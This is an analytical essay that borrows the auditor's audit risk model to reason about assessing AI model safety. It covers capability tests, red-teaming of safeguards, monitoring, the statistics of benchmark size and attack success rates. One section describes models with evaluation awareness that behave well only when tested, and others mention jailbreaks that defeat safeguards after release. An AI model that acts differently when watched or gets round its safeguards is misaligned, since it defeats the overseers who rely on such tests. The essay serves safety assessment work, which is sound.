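Suppose an institution with a vault would have an 80% chance of a material theft without controls, and its controls let through 5% of thefts, so its risk is 4%. Suppose a yard has no controls and also has a 4% risk. Across equal numbers of vaults and yards, the average inherent risk is 42%. The average control risk is 52.5%, counting the yards as 100% because they have no controls to stop a theft. Multiplying these averages gives 22%, though each business has a risk of only 4%.

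Leslie thought Cushing and Loebbecke's article led to the worse mistake of assuming that inherent risk is high wherever controls are weak. An auditor who followed that rule at the yard might put inherent risk at 80%. She would then overestimate the risk of theft by a factor of twenty and do a lot of unnecessary testing.

This seems a little unfair to Cushing and Loebbecke. They proposed defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the company's controls, which allows for a low risk of theft in an unfenced yard. Their proposal is also close to Leslie's own solution, which he said he and his colleagues had published in 1979.

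### Preventive and detective controls

Leslie solves this by dividing controls into two kinds. Preventive controls, such as the vault, make an error or theft less likely. Detective controls, such as a regular count of the certificates, make it more likely that somebody notices afterwards. The auditor combines preventive controls with inherent risk into one prior probability of error, and treats detective controls separately, as a later chance to catch whatever has gone wrong.

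The AICPA's standards separated inherent risk from control risk by counting all controls, including preventive ones, under control risk. Prinsloo reports that Libby, Artman and Willingham (1985) observed that this makes the two risks independent by definition but leaves some of the practical problems of assessing them unsolved.

Either method gives the right answer if the auditor sticks to it. Suppose again that the risk of theft without controls is 80% and that the vault prevents all but 5% of thefts. The institution also counts its certificates, which reveals half of the thefts that still occur. The risk of a theft that the institution doesn't notice is then 80% × 5% × 50%, or 2%. The auditor's result depends on where she counts the vault.

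| Where the auditor counts the vault | First factor | Control risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| With inherent risk (Leslie) | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| With control risk (AICPA) | 80% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Nowhere | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| In both places | 4% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The product comes out twenty times too high if an auditor forgets the vault and twenty times too low if she counts it twice, and both mistakes are easy to make. William Waller, an accounting researcher who published a study of the model in 1993, pointed out that an auditor normally knows something about her client's controls before she assesses inherent risk. She has to judge how risky the company would be without them, and her estimate may already include some of their effect. Waller also argued that an auditor's assessment of control risk tends to cover how well the controls detect errors but not how well they prevent them.

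Leslie's method is probably easier to follow, because the auditor doesn't have to imagine a bank without a vault. The auditor still has to sort the controls with some care. Leslie would count a control as preventive if it allowed the institution to quickly detect a theft and recover the certificates, because that would discourage employees from stealing. He would count it as purely detective if it revealed the theft but did little to help recover the certificates. He wanted accounting firms to give their staff a rule for this, so that nobody could sort controls in whatever way was convenient.

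Leslie said his method protects against dependence between the risks, and it does prevent the double counting in the table. But the method alone does not deal with the other links. The detective controls at firm A still miss more than those at firm B, an aggressive manager can override both kinds of control, and forged records can still pass two of the auditor's tests at once.

### Whether auditors allow for the links

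Some defenders of the model accept that the risks are linked but argue that auditors already take this into account. Researchers have tested that claim in experiments and by examining real audit files.

Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, describe an experiment in which 124 senior auditors and managers assessed inherent and control risk in eight cases. The cases differed in four inherent risk factors and in the results of tests of the controls. Both kinds of information affected both assessments, and auditors who rated one risk higher tended to rate the other higher too. Messier and Austen took this as a sign that auditors are aware of the link and allow for it.

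Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler (2000), in *The Audit Risk Model*, asked experienced auditors to assess the risks in sequence. An auditor's earlier assessments substantially improved predictions of her later ones, even after allowing for the other information in the case. The model requires this because control risk should depend on inherent risk. Dusenbury and colleagues concluded that the result supports practitioners' claims that they use the model properly.

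Their result is the more reassuring of the two. Messier and Austen's correlation could also come from double counting. The AICPA's definition of inherent risk leaves out the company's controls, so strictly, the results of control tests should not have affected the inherent risk assessments. An auditor who lowers both the inherent risk and control risk ratings because the controls did well may be giving credit for the same controls twice.

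Other evidence suggests that auditors mix up the two risks. For *Control and inherent risk assessments in client engagements* (1995), Haskins and Dirsmith sent audit teams a questionnaire about 48 features of a client, such as whether it separated employees' duties properly, and received 146 usable replies. Prinsloo reports that for 37 of the 48, auditors' ratings of how relevant the feature was to inherent risk and to control risk did not differ significantly. (The ratings may still have differed by too little for the survey to detect.) Haskins and Dirsmith suspected that some auditors were assessing familiar controls and calling the result inherent risk.

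The problem seems to have persisted. In AICPA & CIMA's *Risk Assessments Part III Breaking Bad Habits on Inherent Risk* (2023), people who work with accounting firms report that they "almost universally" find some inherent risk assessments that wrongly cite controls or audit procedures.

Waller's study looked at what auditors had written down in real audits. He used about 5,000 risk assessments from 215 audits by the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick, covering customers' debts, inventory and debts to suppliers. He expected the inherent and control risk assessments to be related, but he found no significant association between them. (Blay and colleagues cite his study as having found one, which is a mistake.)

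In most cases the auditors had set control risk at the maximum, probably because skipping tests of the controls and relying on their own tests was more efficient. A rating that hardly varies cannot correlate with much, so the finding doesn't show that the underlying risks were independent or that the auditors had overlooked a link. Setting control risk at the maximum also removes the danger of underestimating it, because the auditor gives the controls no credit, though she may then do more testing than she needs to.

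### Noticing a link and getting its size right

These correlations don't show whether auditors adjusted by the right amount. Suppose three auditors know that firm A is riskier than firm B, and all give firm B a control risk of 10%. For firm A, one raises it to 15%, one to 27% and one to 50%. In an experiment, all three would show a positive relationship between their assessments of inherent risk and control risk. But if firm A's inherent risk is 80%, the products of the two risks are 12%, 22% and 40%, and only 22% is right.

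To find out whether auditors get the size right, researchers need to compare the assessments with what was actually wrong in the accounts. Waller came closest. His data recorded whether the auditors had found a misstatement above a set size for each assertion. Higher inherent risk assessments were weakly associated with more misstatements, and the relationship was considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account alone. Auditors seemed to think carefully about that assertion and then give the others the same rating, even though the rate of misstatements differed between assertions. His data also include only the misstatements that auditors found, so they omit the cases where every check failed together, which matter most here.

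Even an accurate assessment helps only if the auditor acts on it. Mock and Wright (1999) examined the working papers for 74 manufacturing companies and, in Prinsloo's summary, found that only a limited number of risks were related to auditors' plans and that the plans changed little over time. Haskins and Dirsmith noticed that auditors added tests when the control environment looked bad but were reluctant to cut them when it looked good. That reluctance wastes effort, but it may also give some protection against links between risks that nobody has estimated correctly.

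### Merging the two risks into one rating

If inherent and control risk are so hard to separate, auditors could skip the multiplication and judge directly how likely it is that an error arose and got past the controls. US standards allowed this for a long time. A direct judgment does not assume that the two risks are independent, but it can give two very different companies the same rating.

Blay and colleagues studied this using the working papers of 78 audits from 1996 to 1999, all from one office of a Big 4 accounting firm. The auditors had rated inherent and control risk for each client's revenue as low, medium or high. Blay and colleagues scored these ratings as 1, 2 or 3 and multiplied the two scores to get a merged score. A merged score of 3 could mean a client with high inherent risk and good controls, or one with low inherent risk and bad controls.

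The two ratings had a correlation of 0.75, so such clients were uncommon, and at least half of the 78 were rated low on both. Merging the ratings still lost information about the kind of evidence auditors collected, measured by how independent it was of the client. Inherent risk alone was significantly related to this measure, but the merged score was not. This fits the earlier example of the forged records, where the auditor needed different evidence, not just more. From a merged rating, she may learn that she needs to do more work but not which kind.

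The study is too weak to support much beyond this. Most of the clients were technology companies, and every audit ended in a clean opinion. The text and tables in Blay and colleagues' paper are inconsistent about how the merged score related to the amount and timing of testing. The paper also describes the independence scale in opposite directions in different places, so it is unclear whether auditors used more or less independent evidence for riskier clients. Either way, the relationship between risk and independence disappears when the ratings are merged.

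Standard-setters have since decided against merging the two assessments. The AICPA's SAS 145, which applies to accounting periods ending on or after December 15, 2023, requires auditors to document them separately, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons learned from the first year of SAS 145*. The IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* also lists separate assessment as a change to the international rules.

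Under the AICPA's standard, an auditor who does not plan to test whether the controls work must set control risk at the maximum. The combined risk must then equal inherent risk, as it would if she multiplied inherent risk by a control risk of 100%. One firm previously used a table that rated the combined risk "moderate" or "high" when inherent risk was low and control risk was high. It now rates the combined risk "low" in those areas and has reduced its samples there.

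That reduction is justified if inherent risk is low, as it is for theft of concrete supports from the yard. But if the auditor called it low because she had the company's controls in mind, she is now relying on controls she has not tested. The AICPA found that inherent risk assessments still cite controls, which suggests this will sometimes happen.

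## Applying the division to an AI model

An assessor can use the auditor's three risks to sort the evidence about an AI model. This is an analogy, and nobody has shown that the formula works for AI. Some of the vocabulary is already in use. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, puts tests of a model's abilities under the heading "Inherent Risk Assessment" and tests of its safeguards under "Residual Risk Assessment".

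### Translating the terms

An auditor assesses risk for one assertion at a time. The AI counterpart of an assertion is the claim that a particular threat model will not come true, for example that a criminal gang with no skilled hackers could not use this model to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom. The claim has to specify who the attackers are, because a model may help an amateur a lot even if it doesn't help an expert. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators should be more specific about which attackers their tests are meant to represent, so that others can check the assumptions.

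A model can be high-risk under one threat model and low-risk under another, just as nobody would steal the concrete supports but accountants could easily misvalue them. Some problems, such as a jailbreak that works on every topic, affect many threat models. The PCAOB similarly tells auditors to assess some risks, such as an ineffective control environment, for the accounts as a whole because they could affect many assertions.

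The counterpart of materiality is a harm threshold, the level of harm at which the assessor would call the model unsafe. Developers mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of abilities the model would need to do so. Capabilities are easier to test than harm, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on the attackers, their targets and the path from attacker to target.

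| In an audit | For an AI model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Chance that the model would cause or enable the harm with no safeguards | Capability evaluations |
| Control risk | Chance that safeguards and live monitoring fail to stop it | Red-teaming of the safeguards |
| Detection risk | Chance that the assessor's tests miss an unsafe model | How often the same tests catch known problems |
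| Audit risk | Chance of approving an unsafe model | The other three combined |

Google DeepMind and many others use the term "residual risk" for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It corresponds to inherent and control risk combined, excluding detection risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, safety-critical industries have a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. Testing a model makes the risk owner less likely to be wrong about how safe it is, but it makes the model safer only if somebody acts on the results.

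### Where each kind of evidence belongs

Capability evaluations inform inherent risk. For misuse, they include automated tests, work by expert red-teamers, and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. The assessor has to remove or bypass the safeguards before testing, or she will count their effect twice. Suppose a model would enable the harm 90% of the time, and its training to refuse harmful requests prevents half of that, leaving 45%. An assessor who tests the model with its refusals intact will put inherent risk at 45%. If she then multiplies by a control risk of 50% to allow for the refusals, she gets 22.5% instead of 45%.

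An auditor judges inherent risk mainly from what she knows about the business. An AI assessor relies much more on tests, which can miss capabilities. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk, so nobody has to assess its safeguards. If the tests miss a capability, inherent risk looks lower than it is, and the safeguards may be too weak for what the model can do. Google DeepMind partly guards against this with "alert thresholds", designed to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

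Red-teaming the safeguards is what auditors call a test of controls. Under both the PCAOB's *AS 2301* and the AICPA's standard, auditors give no credit to untested controls. By the same rule, control risk would be at the maximum for a filter that nobody has red-teamed. It is also close to the maximum for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without most of the safeguards that a company would apply on its own servers.

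The PCAOB requires auditors to test significant accounts directly, however good the controls are. The nearest AI equivalent is to test the finished product as users will receive it, with its safeguards on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns against assuming that a test version behaves like the deployed one without checking that the two match, and points out that safe components can combine into an unsafe system. Detection risk applies to these direct tests.

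Monitoring is harder to place because it is both a control and a source of evidence. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on audits of internal control, excludes an auditor's own procedures from the company's controls. By the same rule, the developer's live monitoring belongs under control risk, and the assessor's reading of the records belongs under detection risk.

### A misuse example

In the example of the gang and the hospital, if inherent risk is 90%, control risk is 50% and detection risk is 20% (again, invented numbers), the product is 9%.

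Of 1,000 hypothetical models like this one, 900 could give the gang the help it needs, and 450 of those are unsafe because their safeguards would fail to stop it. The assessor's tests miss 90 of the unsafe models. The other 550 models are safe, either because they lack the ability or because their safeguards work, and they all pass if there are no false alarms. So 640 models pass and 90 of them are unsafe, which makes the probability that the model is unsafe, given that the assessor found nothing, about 14%.

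Leslie's formula would give 47%, because it leaves out the cases where the controls caught the problem. Those cases should be counted here, as in Kinney's correction, because a capable model with working safeguards is safe to release and passes the tests.

Now suppose that inherent risk is only 10%. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the ability and 50 of those are unsafe. Ten of the unsafe models pass, as do all 950 safe ones. The product is 1% and the probability that a model that passed is unsafe is 1.04%, so the two figures are now almost equal.

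| | Inherent risk | Control risk | Detection risk | Product | Probability that the model is unsafe, given that nothing was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 90% | 50% | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| Low inherent risk | 10% | 50% | 20% | 1% | 1.04% |
| Strong safeguards | 90% | 5% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.93% |
| Open weights | 90% | 100% | 20% | 18% | 64% |

The third row shows that a very capable model does not necessarily produce a large gap. The gap depends on the probability that the model was unsafe before the assessor tested it, which is inherent risk times control risk. With strong safeguards this probability is 4.5%, and the two answers nearly agree. With open weights it is 90%, and a developer who reported the product would assign an 18% risk to a model that is probably unsafe.

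As in Leslie's audits, the product also allows weaker tests than it should. If the assessor in the first example wants a risk of 5%, the product allows tests that miss 11% of unsafe models, but she needs tests that miss no more than 6.4%.

### Counting one result twice

Suppose that the direct test in the first example was a red team's attack on the finished product. It found nothing, and the probability that the model is unsafe fell from 45% to 14%. But the red team was attacking the safeguards, so its failure is also evidence that they work. If the assessor uses the result to reassess control risk instead, the odds that the safeguards are inadequate fall from 1 to 1 to 0.2 to 1, which is a probability of 17%. Multiplying by the inherent risk of 90% gives a 15% chance that the model is unsafe. (The two answers differ slightly because a clean test of the whole product is also weak evidence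 that the model lacks the ability.)

Either method is reasonable, but using both is a mistake because it counts the attack twice. If the assessor lowers control risk to 17% and then also counts the attack as a test with a detection risk of 20%, the product falls to 3% and the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 3.4%, a drop of about three-quarters with no new evidence.

The PCAOB helps prevent this by requiring auditors to test a control directly. They may not infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts, partly because there may have been no errors for the control to catch. Similarly, a red team might fail to get dangerous instructions because the model lacks the information, in which case the failure is not evidence that the safeguards work.

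Auditors may still test a control and an account balance at the same time. The PCAOB calls this a dual-purpose test and requires the auditor to design it for both aims. For example, she might check whether a manager approved an invoice and whether the company recorded the right amount. A red team could likewise record whether each safeguard blocked each attempt and, separately, whether any answer that got through would have helped an attacker. An assessor who is told only that there was "no harmful output" can count that result as evidence only once.

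An assessor can make the same mistake with monitoring records. A monitor may raise few alarms because it misses most harmful conversations, but the assessor might conclude from a month with few alarms that few people attempt the harm, that the other safeguards are stopping them, and that her own review found no problems.

She also needs to read a sample of the conversations that the monitor let through. Suppose users had 100 harmful conversations and the monitor flagged 70. If she reads only the flagged ones, she cannot find any of the other 30, so her detection risk for those failures, which matter most, is 100%.

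### The missing record of failures

All of these calculations need rates, and there is little past experience with AI models from which to estimate them. Auditors' estimates are also rough, as Kinney said, but auditors have more evidence. They can check whether an account has a history of errors and how a control performed in earlier audits, and they can calculate how often a random sample would miss a given error rate. To know that a test misses 20% of unsafe models, an AI assessor would need to try it on many models already known to be unsafe.

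Developers could instead use Murray and colleagues' method, which is described more fully in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). It starts with the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, which the team based on past cases, threat intelligence and expert review. They then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. For one of their nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts estimated these changes from a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models prompted to act as experts, and one human expert checked for implausible figures.

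The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, and the hardest tasks matter most for the most capable models. The simulated experts tended to predict less total risk than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree.

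Uncertain inputs make the answer very uncertain. Suppose the assessor in the hospital example can only say that inherent risk is between 50% and 95%, control risk between 30% and 70%, and detection risk between 10% and 40%. The probability that the model is unsafe after a clean result could then be anywhere from 1.7% to 44%. A developer who reported only 14% would be hiding how wide that range is.

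### Changes after release

A company's accounts describe a past period, but a judgment that a model is safe enough is about its future use. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) expect evidence about a model's own behaviour to go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. They expect evidence about access controls and record-keeping to last longer, and evidence about how the company makes decisions to last longest. This ranking is their judgment, not a measurement, but it seems plausible.

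Auditors deal with a smaller version of this problem, because they never have to give an opinion on next year's accounts. An auditor who tests a balance in October for accounts that close in December has to do more work to cover the remaining months, and the PCAOB warns that the risk of missing a misstatement grows with the gap. Reports on internal control also include a warning that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

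In the hospital example, 640 models passed, and 450 of them were safe only because their safeguards worked. If a new jailbreak appears a month after release and defeats the safeguards on a fifth of those 450, another 90 models become unsafe. The probability that a model that passed is unsafe then doubles from 14% to 28%, even though no test result was wrong when the assessor reported it.

Google DeepMind repeats its full capability assessment if a later version of a model is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. That is sensible, but a jailbreak can raise control risk even when the model has not changed. An assessor should therefore date each of her figures and decide in advance which events would make her revise them.

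### Developers who assess themselves

US law requires the auditors of public companies to be independent of the companies they audit. AI developers do much of their own testing. Gomez and colleagues found that outside assessors mostly examine particular capabilities and safeguards, and found little evidence that anyone outside a developer checks how the whole company manages risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's rules, welcomes several of the latest changes but criticises their continued reliance on internal judgment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a review process that borrows from business accounting and uses outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest.

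A developer's testing of its own model most resembles internal audit, in which employees check the company's controls and report to its board. Investors do not accept internal audit as a substitute for an outside audit. In strict auditing terms, a developer's own tests before release are part of its controls, so the 20% miss rate in the example belongs under control risk if only the developer's staff ran the tests. The product is still 9% after this change, but the new classification makes it clear that nobody independent has checked any of the figures.

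Self-assessment is especially risky with a formula that multiplies, because small biases compound. Suppose a developer's staff are slightly too optimistic and estimate each of the three risks a third too low, using 60%, 33% and 13% instead of 90%, 50% and 20%. None of these estimates looks outrageous, but the product falls from 9% to 2.7%, and the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 14% to 3.2%. This can happen even if the staff are honest, since they may have designed the safeguards and tests around the same mistaken idea of what an attacker would do.

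### Harms of different sizes

Auditors can express most misstatements in money, add them up and compare the total with a materiality threshold. AI harms range from an offensive reply to mass death, and there is no agreed common unit for them. Benchmarks don't help much, since Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 they reviewed distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

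The audit formula gives the chance of a mistake but doesn't account for how bad the mistake would be. Suppose a model has a 14% chance of being unsafe under the hospital threat model, with damage of $10 million if it is, and a 1% chance of being unsafe under another threat model, with damage of $10 billion if it is. The first risk is 14 times as likely, but its expected damage is $1.4 million, compared with $100 million for the second. Some developers do include severity, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability. An assessor who uses the audit formula should at least set a lower acceptable risk for threat models with worse outcomes.

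### A model that reacts to the test

A model with evaluation awareness may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, whereas an invoice stays the same when an auditor examines it. The closest counterpart in auditing is fraud by management, because managers know the auditor is coming and can prepare.

Auditing standards treat this as a separate problem from honest mistakes. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, and more likely to miss fraud by managers than by other employees. The IAASB also shares Shibano's concern that procedures for finding honest mistakes may miss fraud.

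Detection risk in the formula is therefore no longer one number. Suppose that 45 of the 450 unsafe models in the hospital example behave well whenever somebody tests them. The tests miss all 45 and 20% of the other 405, for a total of 126, so the probability that a model that passed is unsafe rises from 14% to 19%. Even if the assessor runs enough additional tests of the same kind to catch all 405, the 45 still pass along with the 550 safe models, and the probability never falls below 7.6%. An assessor who believed that all unsafe models were equally easy to catch would think she had brought it close to zero.

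*The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), makes a similar point about fraud, telling auditors not to respond merely by taking larger samples. The PCAOB requires some unpredictability, which auditors can achieve by arriving unannounced, changing the timing of their tests or checking items they would normally consider too small. AI assessors can copy this to some extent by varying their tests and making them resemble ordinary use. Surprise alone is less useful against a model than against a manager, because a model may recognise an unannounced test from its wording.

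## How far a single test result can move the judgment

In the hospital example, the assessor's tests missed 20% of unsafe models. A real assessor rarely knows that rate. She has a result, such as no harmful answers to 520 harmful requests, and has to work out how far it should change her mind.

How far a single test result should move the judgment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a test, but an unsafe model would probably do the same, the result is almost no evidence of safety, despite the large number of requests.

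### A run with no harmful answers

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of requests, each independently of the others. As with the auditor's sample of items, the chance that all *n* answers are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To compare a higher harm rate *p*₁ with a lower one *p*₀, the assessor divides one probability by the other:

likelihood ratio = (1 − p₁)ⁿ / (1 − p₀)ⁿ

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose the assessor would accept a harm rate of 0.05% but not 0.1%. A model with the higher rate has a 59.4% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 520 requests, and a model with the lower rate has a 77.1% chance, so the likelihood ratio for that result is 0.77. If the assessor started out thinking that the two rates were equally likely, the result should lower her probability for the higher rate only from 50% to 43.5%.

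The same 520 requests are a much better test of higher rates. A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful answers, and it gives none only 0.5% of the time. A model with a 0.5% rate gives none 7.4% of the time. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.073, so a result of no harmful answers lowers the probability of the 1% rate from 50% to 6.8%.

Kaur also calculates how much evidence a single harmful answer among the 520 provides. The table converts these results into probabilities, using a starting probability of 50% in each case.

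| Harm rates compared | Probability of the higher rate after no harmful answers | Probability of the higher rate after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 43.5% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49.3% | 66% |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 49.9% | 67% |

Kaur concludes that at rates near 1%, a clean run is stronger evidence than one observed failure (1.4 times as strong, on a logarithmic scale). This is correct, but both results are evidence of safety at those rates, because even the better model should give two or three harmful answers. A single failure counts against the model only when the higher of the two rates being compared is below about 0.27%, and it is stronger evidence than a clean run only below about 0.13%. For very rare harms, one failure still doubles the odds that the model is the worse one, while a clean run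 changes those odds almost not at all.

If testers can reproduce a harmful answer, they know that the model can produce it. They can't rule out that possibility with any number of runs in which the answer doesn't appear.

### The rule of three

An assessor who has no two particular rates in mind can ask instead which rates would make a clean run surprising. The usual method is to find the rate at which it would happen only 5% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient is harmed:

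(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming their operations had no deaths or complications. For 520 requests without a harmful answer, the limit is about 0.57%, or one in 174.

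The rule of three gives an upper limit on a rate, not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate, but that does not mean the new agent is probably worse. The paper instead starts from a prior centred on the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimate is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%.

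The prior matters a great deal when nothing has gone wrong yet. An AI assessor could centre her prior on the developer's previous model, but she would have less reason to trust that prior because the new model may have abilities the old one lacked.

Using the upper limit as a cautious input to a further calculation can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had tested about 13,000 healthy babies without a false alarm. Using the rule-of-three upper limit for the false-alarm rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Winkler and colleagues got 5.3% with their best estimate of the rate. Similarly, if an assessor uses the upper limit for a monitor that has never raised a false alarm, she will take its first alarm less seriously than she should.

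The rule also assumes that the grader catches every harmful answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the side effects of medical treatments, advises readers who see "zero events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied. In AI tests, the grader is often another model. If it catches only half of the harmful answers, the limit for 520 clean results doubles to about 1.15%.

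### When no benchmark is large enough

Kaur turns the likelihood ratio round to find how many requests a benchmark needs. To multiply the odds by a factor τ when comparing a harm rate *p* with a fraction *r* of it, the number is roughly

n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

Halving the odds that a model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% takes 138 test requests without a failure. The same comparison between a rate and half that rate takes 13,862 requests if the higher rate is 0.01%, and 138,629 if it is 0.001%. An assessor who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay has to cut the odds of the higher rate to 1 to 100. If she starts from even odds, that takes 915 requests without a failure when the higher rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

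Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 requests, which puts the boundary at about 0.0014%, or one harmful answer in 72,000. Below that rate, no benchmark of feasible size can even halve the odds. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

The boundary depends on Kaur's choices. A developer who could run a million independent requests would lower the boundary to one in 720,000, and comparing the higher rate with zero instead of with half that rate would halve the number of requests required. But the general point holds, and it matters for widely used models. If people make a million attempts to get help with a weapon and the model gives harmful answers to one in 100,000, ten attempts succeed.

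Kaur then compares eight published test suites with these requirements. To keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, a suite needs 299 requests if the model's harm rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites meet the first requirement, and none meets the second. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 73% chance of getting through StrongREJECT's 313 requests without a harmful answer.

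Comparing two models is even harder. If one had a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time. A suite would need about 3,700 requests per model to detect it 80% of the time. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% but poor evidence that the model is safer than its predecessor.

This audit covers only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur also compared the requests in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The two suites' requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This matters because a limit calculated from a benchmark applies only to requests like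 those in it. The queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether real attackers' requests are any closer to those in the suites.

### What a pass or a fail leaves out

Most benchmarks report less than this arithmetic requires. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) reduce safety to pass or fail. They object that benchmarks typically give no confidence intervals. Without them, a suite with no failures in 100 requests and one with no failures in 10,000 would both report a failure rate of 0%, though the upper limits on the true rate are 3% and 0.03%. Yu and colleagues suggest calling such figures "observed frequencies" instead of probabilities. Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they do not cover.

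A pass also doesn't show how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 will almost certainly pass a test that makes the request once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper from Anthropic. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the harmful behaviour, and they can do this even when the model's actual answer was harmless. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they use the ten highest in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of requests.

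They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but 900 passes alone would have given only an upper limit of one in 300. Kaur's boundary applies to counts of passes and failures, so it may not limit this method.

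Jones and colleagues' method for estimating risk after release is not yet dependable. Across their tests of the riskiest single request, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that users' requests after release will be like those in the test, and that assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal.

### Searches that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A red team that adapts to the model can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of requests. Kaur imagines a search that finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Here "safe" means that the risk is acceptable, not zero. If the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 10% divided by 90%, or 0.11. To reach the same ratio between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 requests with no harmful responses.

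The second percentage matters as much as the first. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, and that three different searches each find harm in 90% of the unsafe ones.

| Share of safe models in which the search finds harm | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 10 | 135 | 6.9% |
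| 90% | 10 | 90 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the search has not changed the probability, which was 10% before it began. The red team's method works on 90% of unsafe models in all three searches, so a developer who reported only that figure would not be telling readers which of the three was run.

These percentages are invented, and measuring real ones is difficult. Kaur says developers routinely build models with a known problem, and a red team could measure the first rate on them, but developers almost never report the result. The rate for safe models is harder to establish because it requires a model already known to be safe. If the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, the rate measured on the known bad model will be too optimistic.

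The assessor also has to count searches correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last reply, has run one search, not 100. A second search has to start afresh, preferably with someone who hasn't seen the first attempt.

Red teams commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this figure depends heavily on how the testers count. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one. They criticise a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method, based on 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, based on one response per request.

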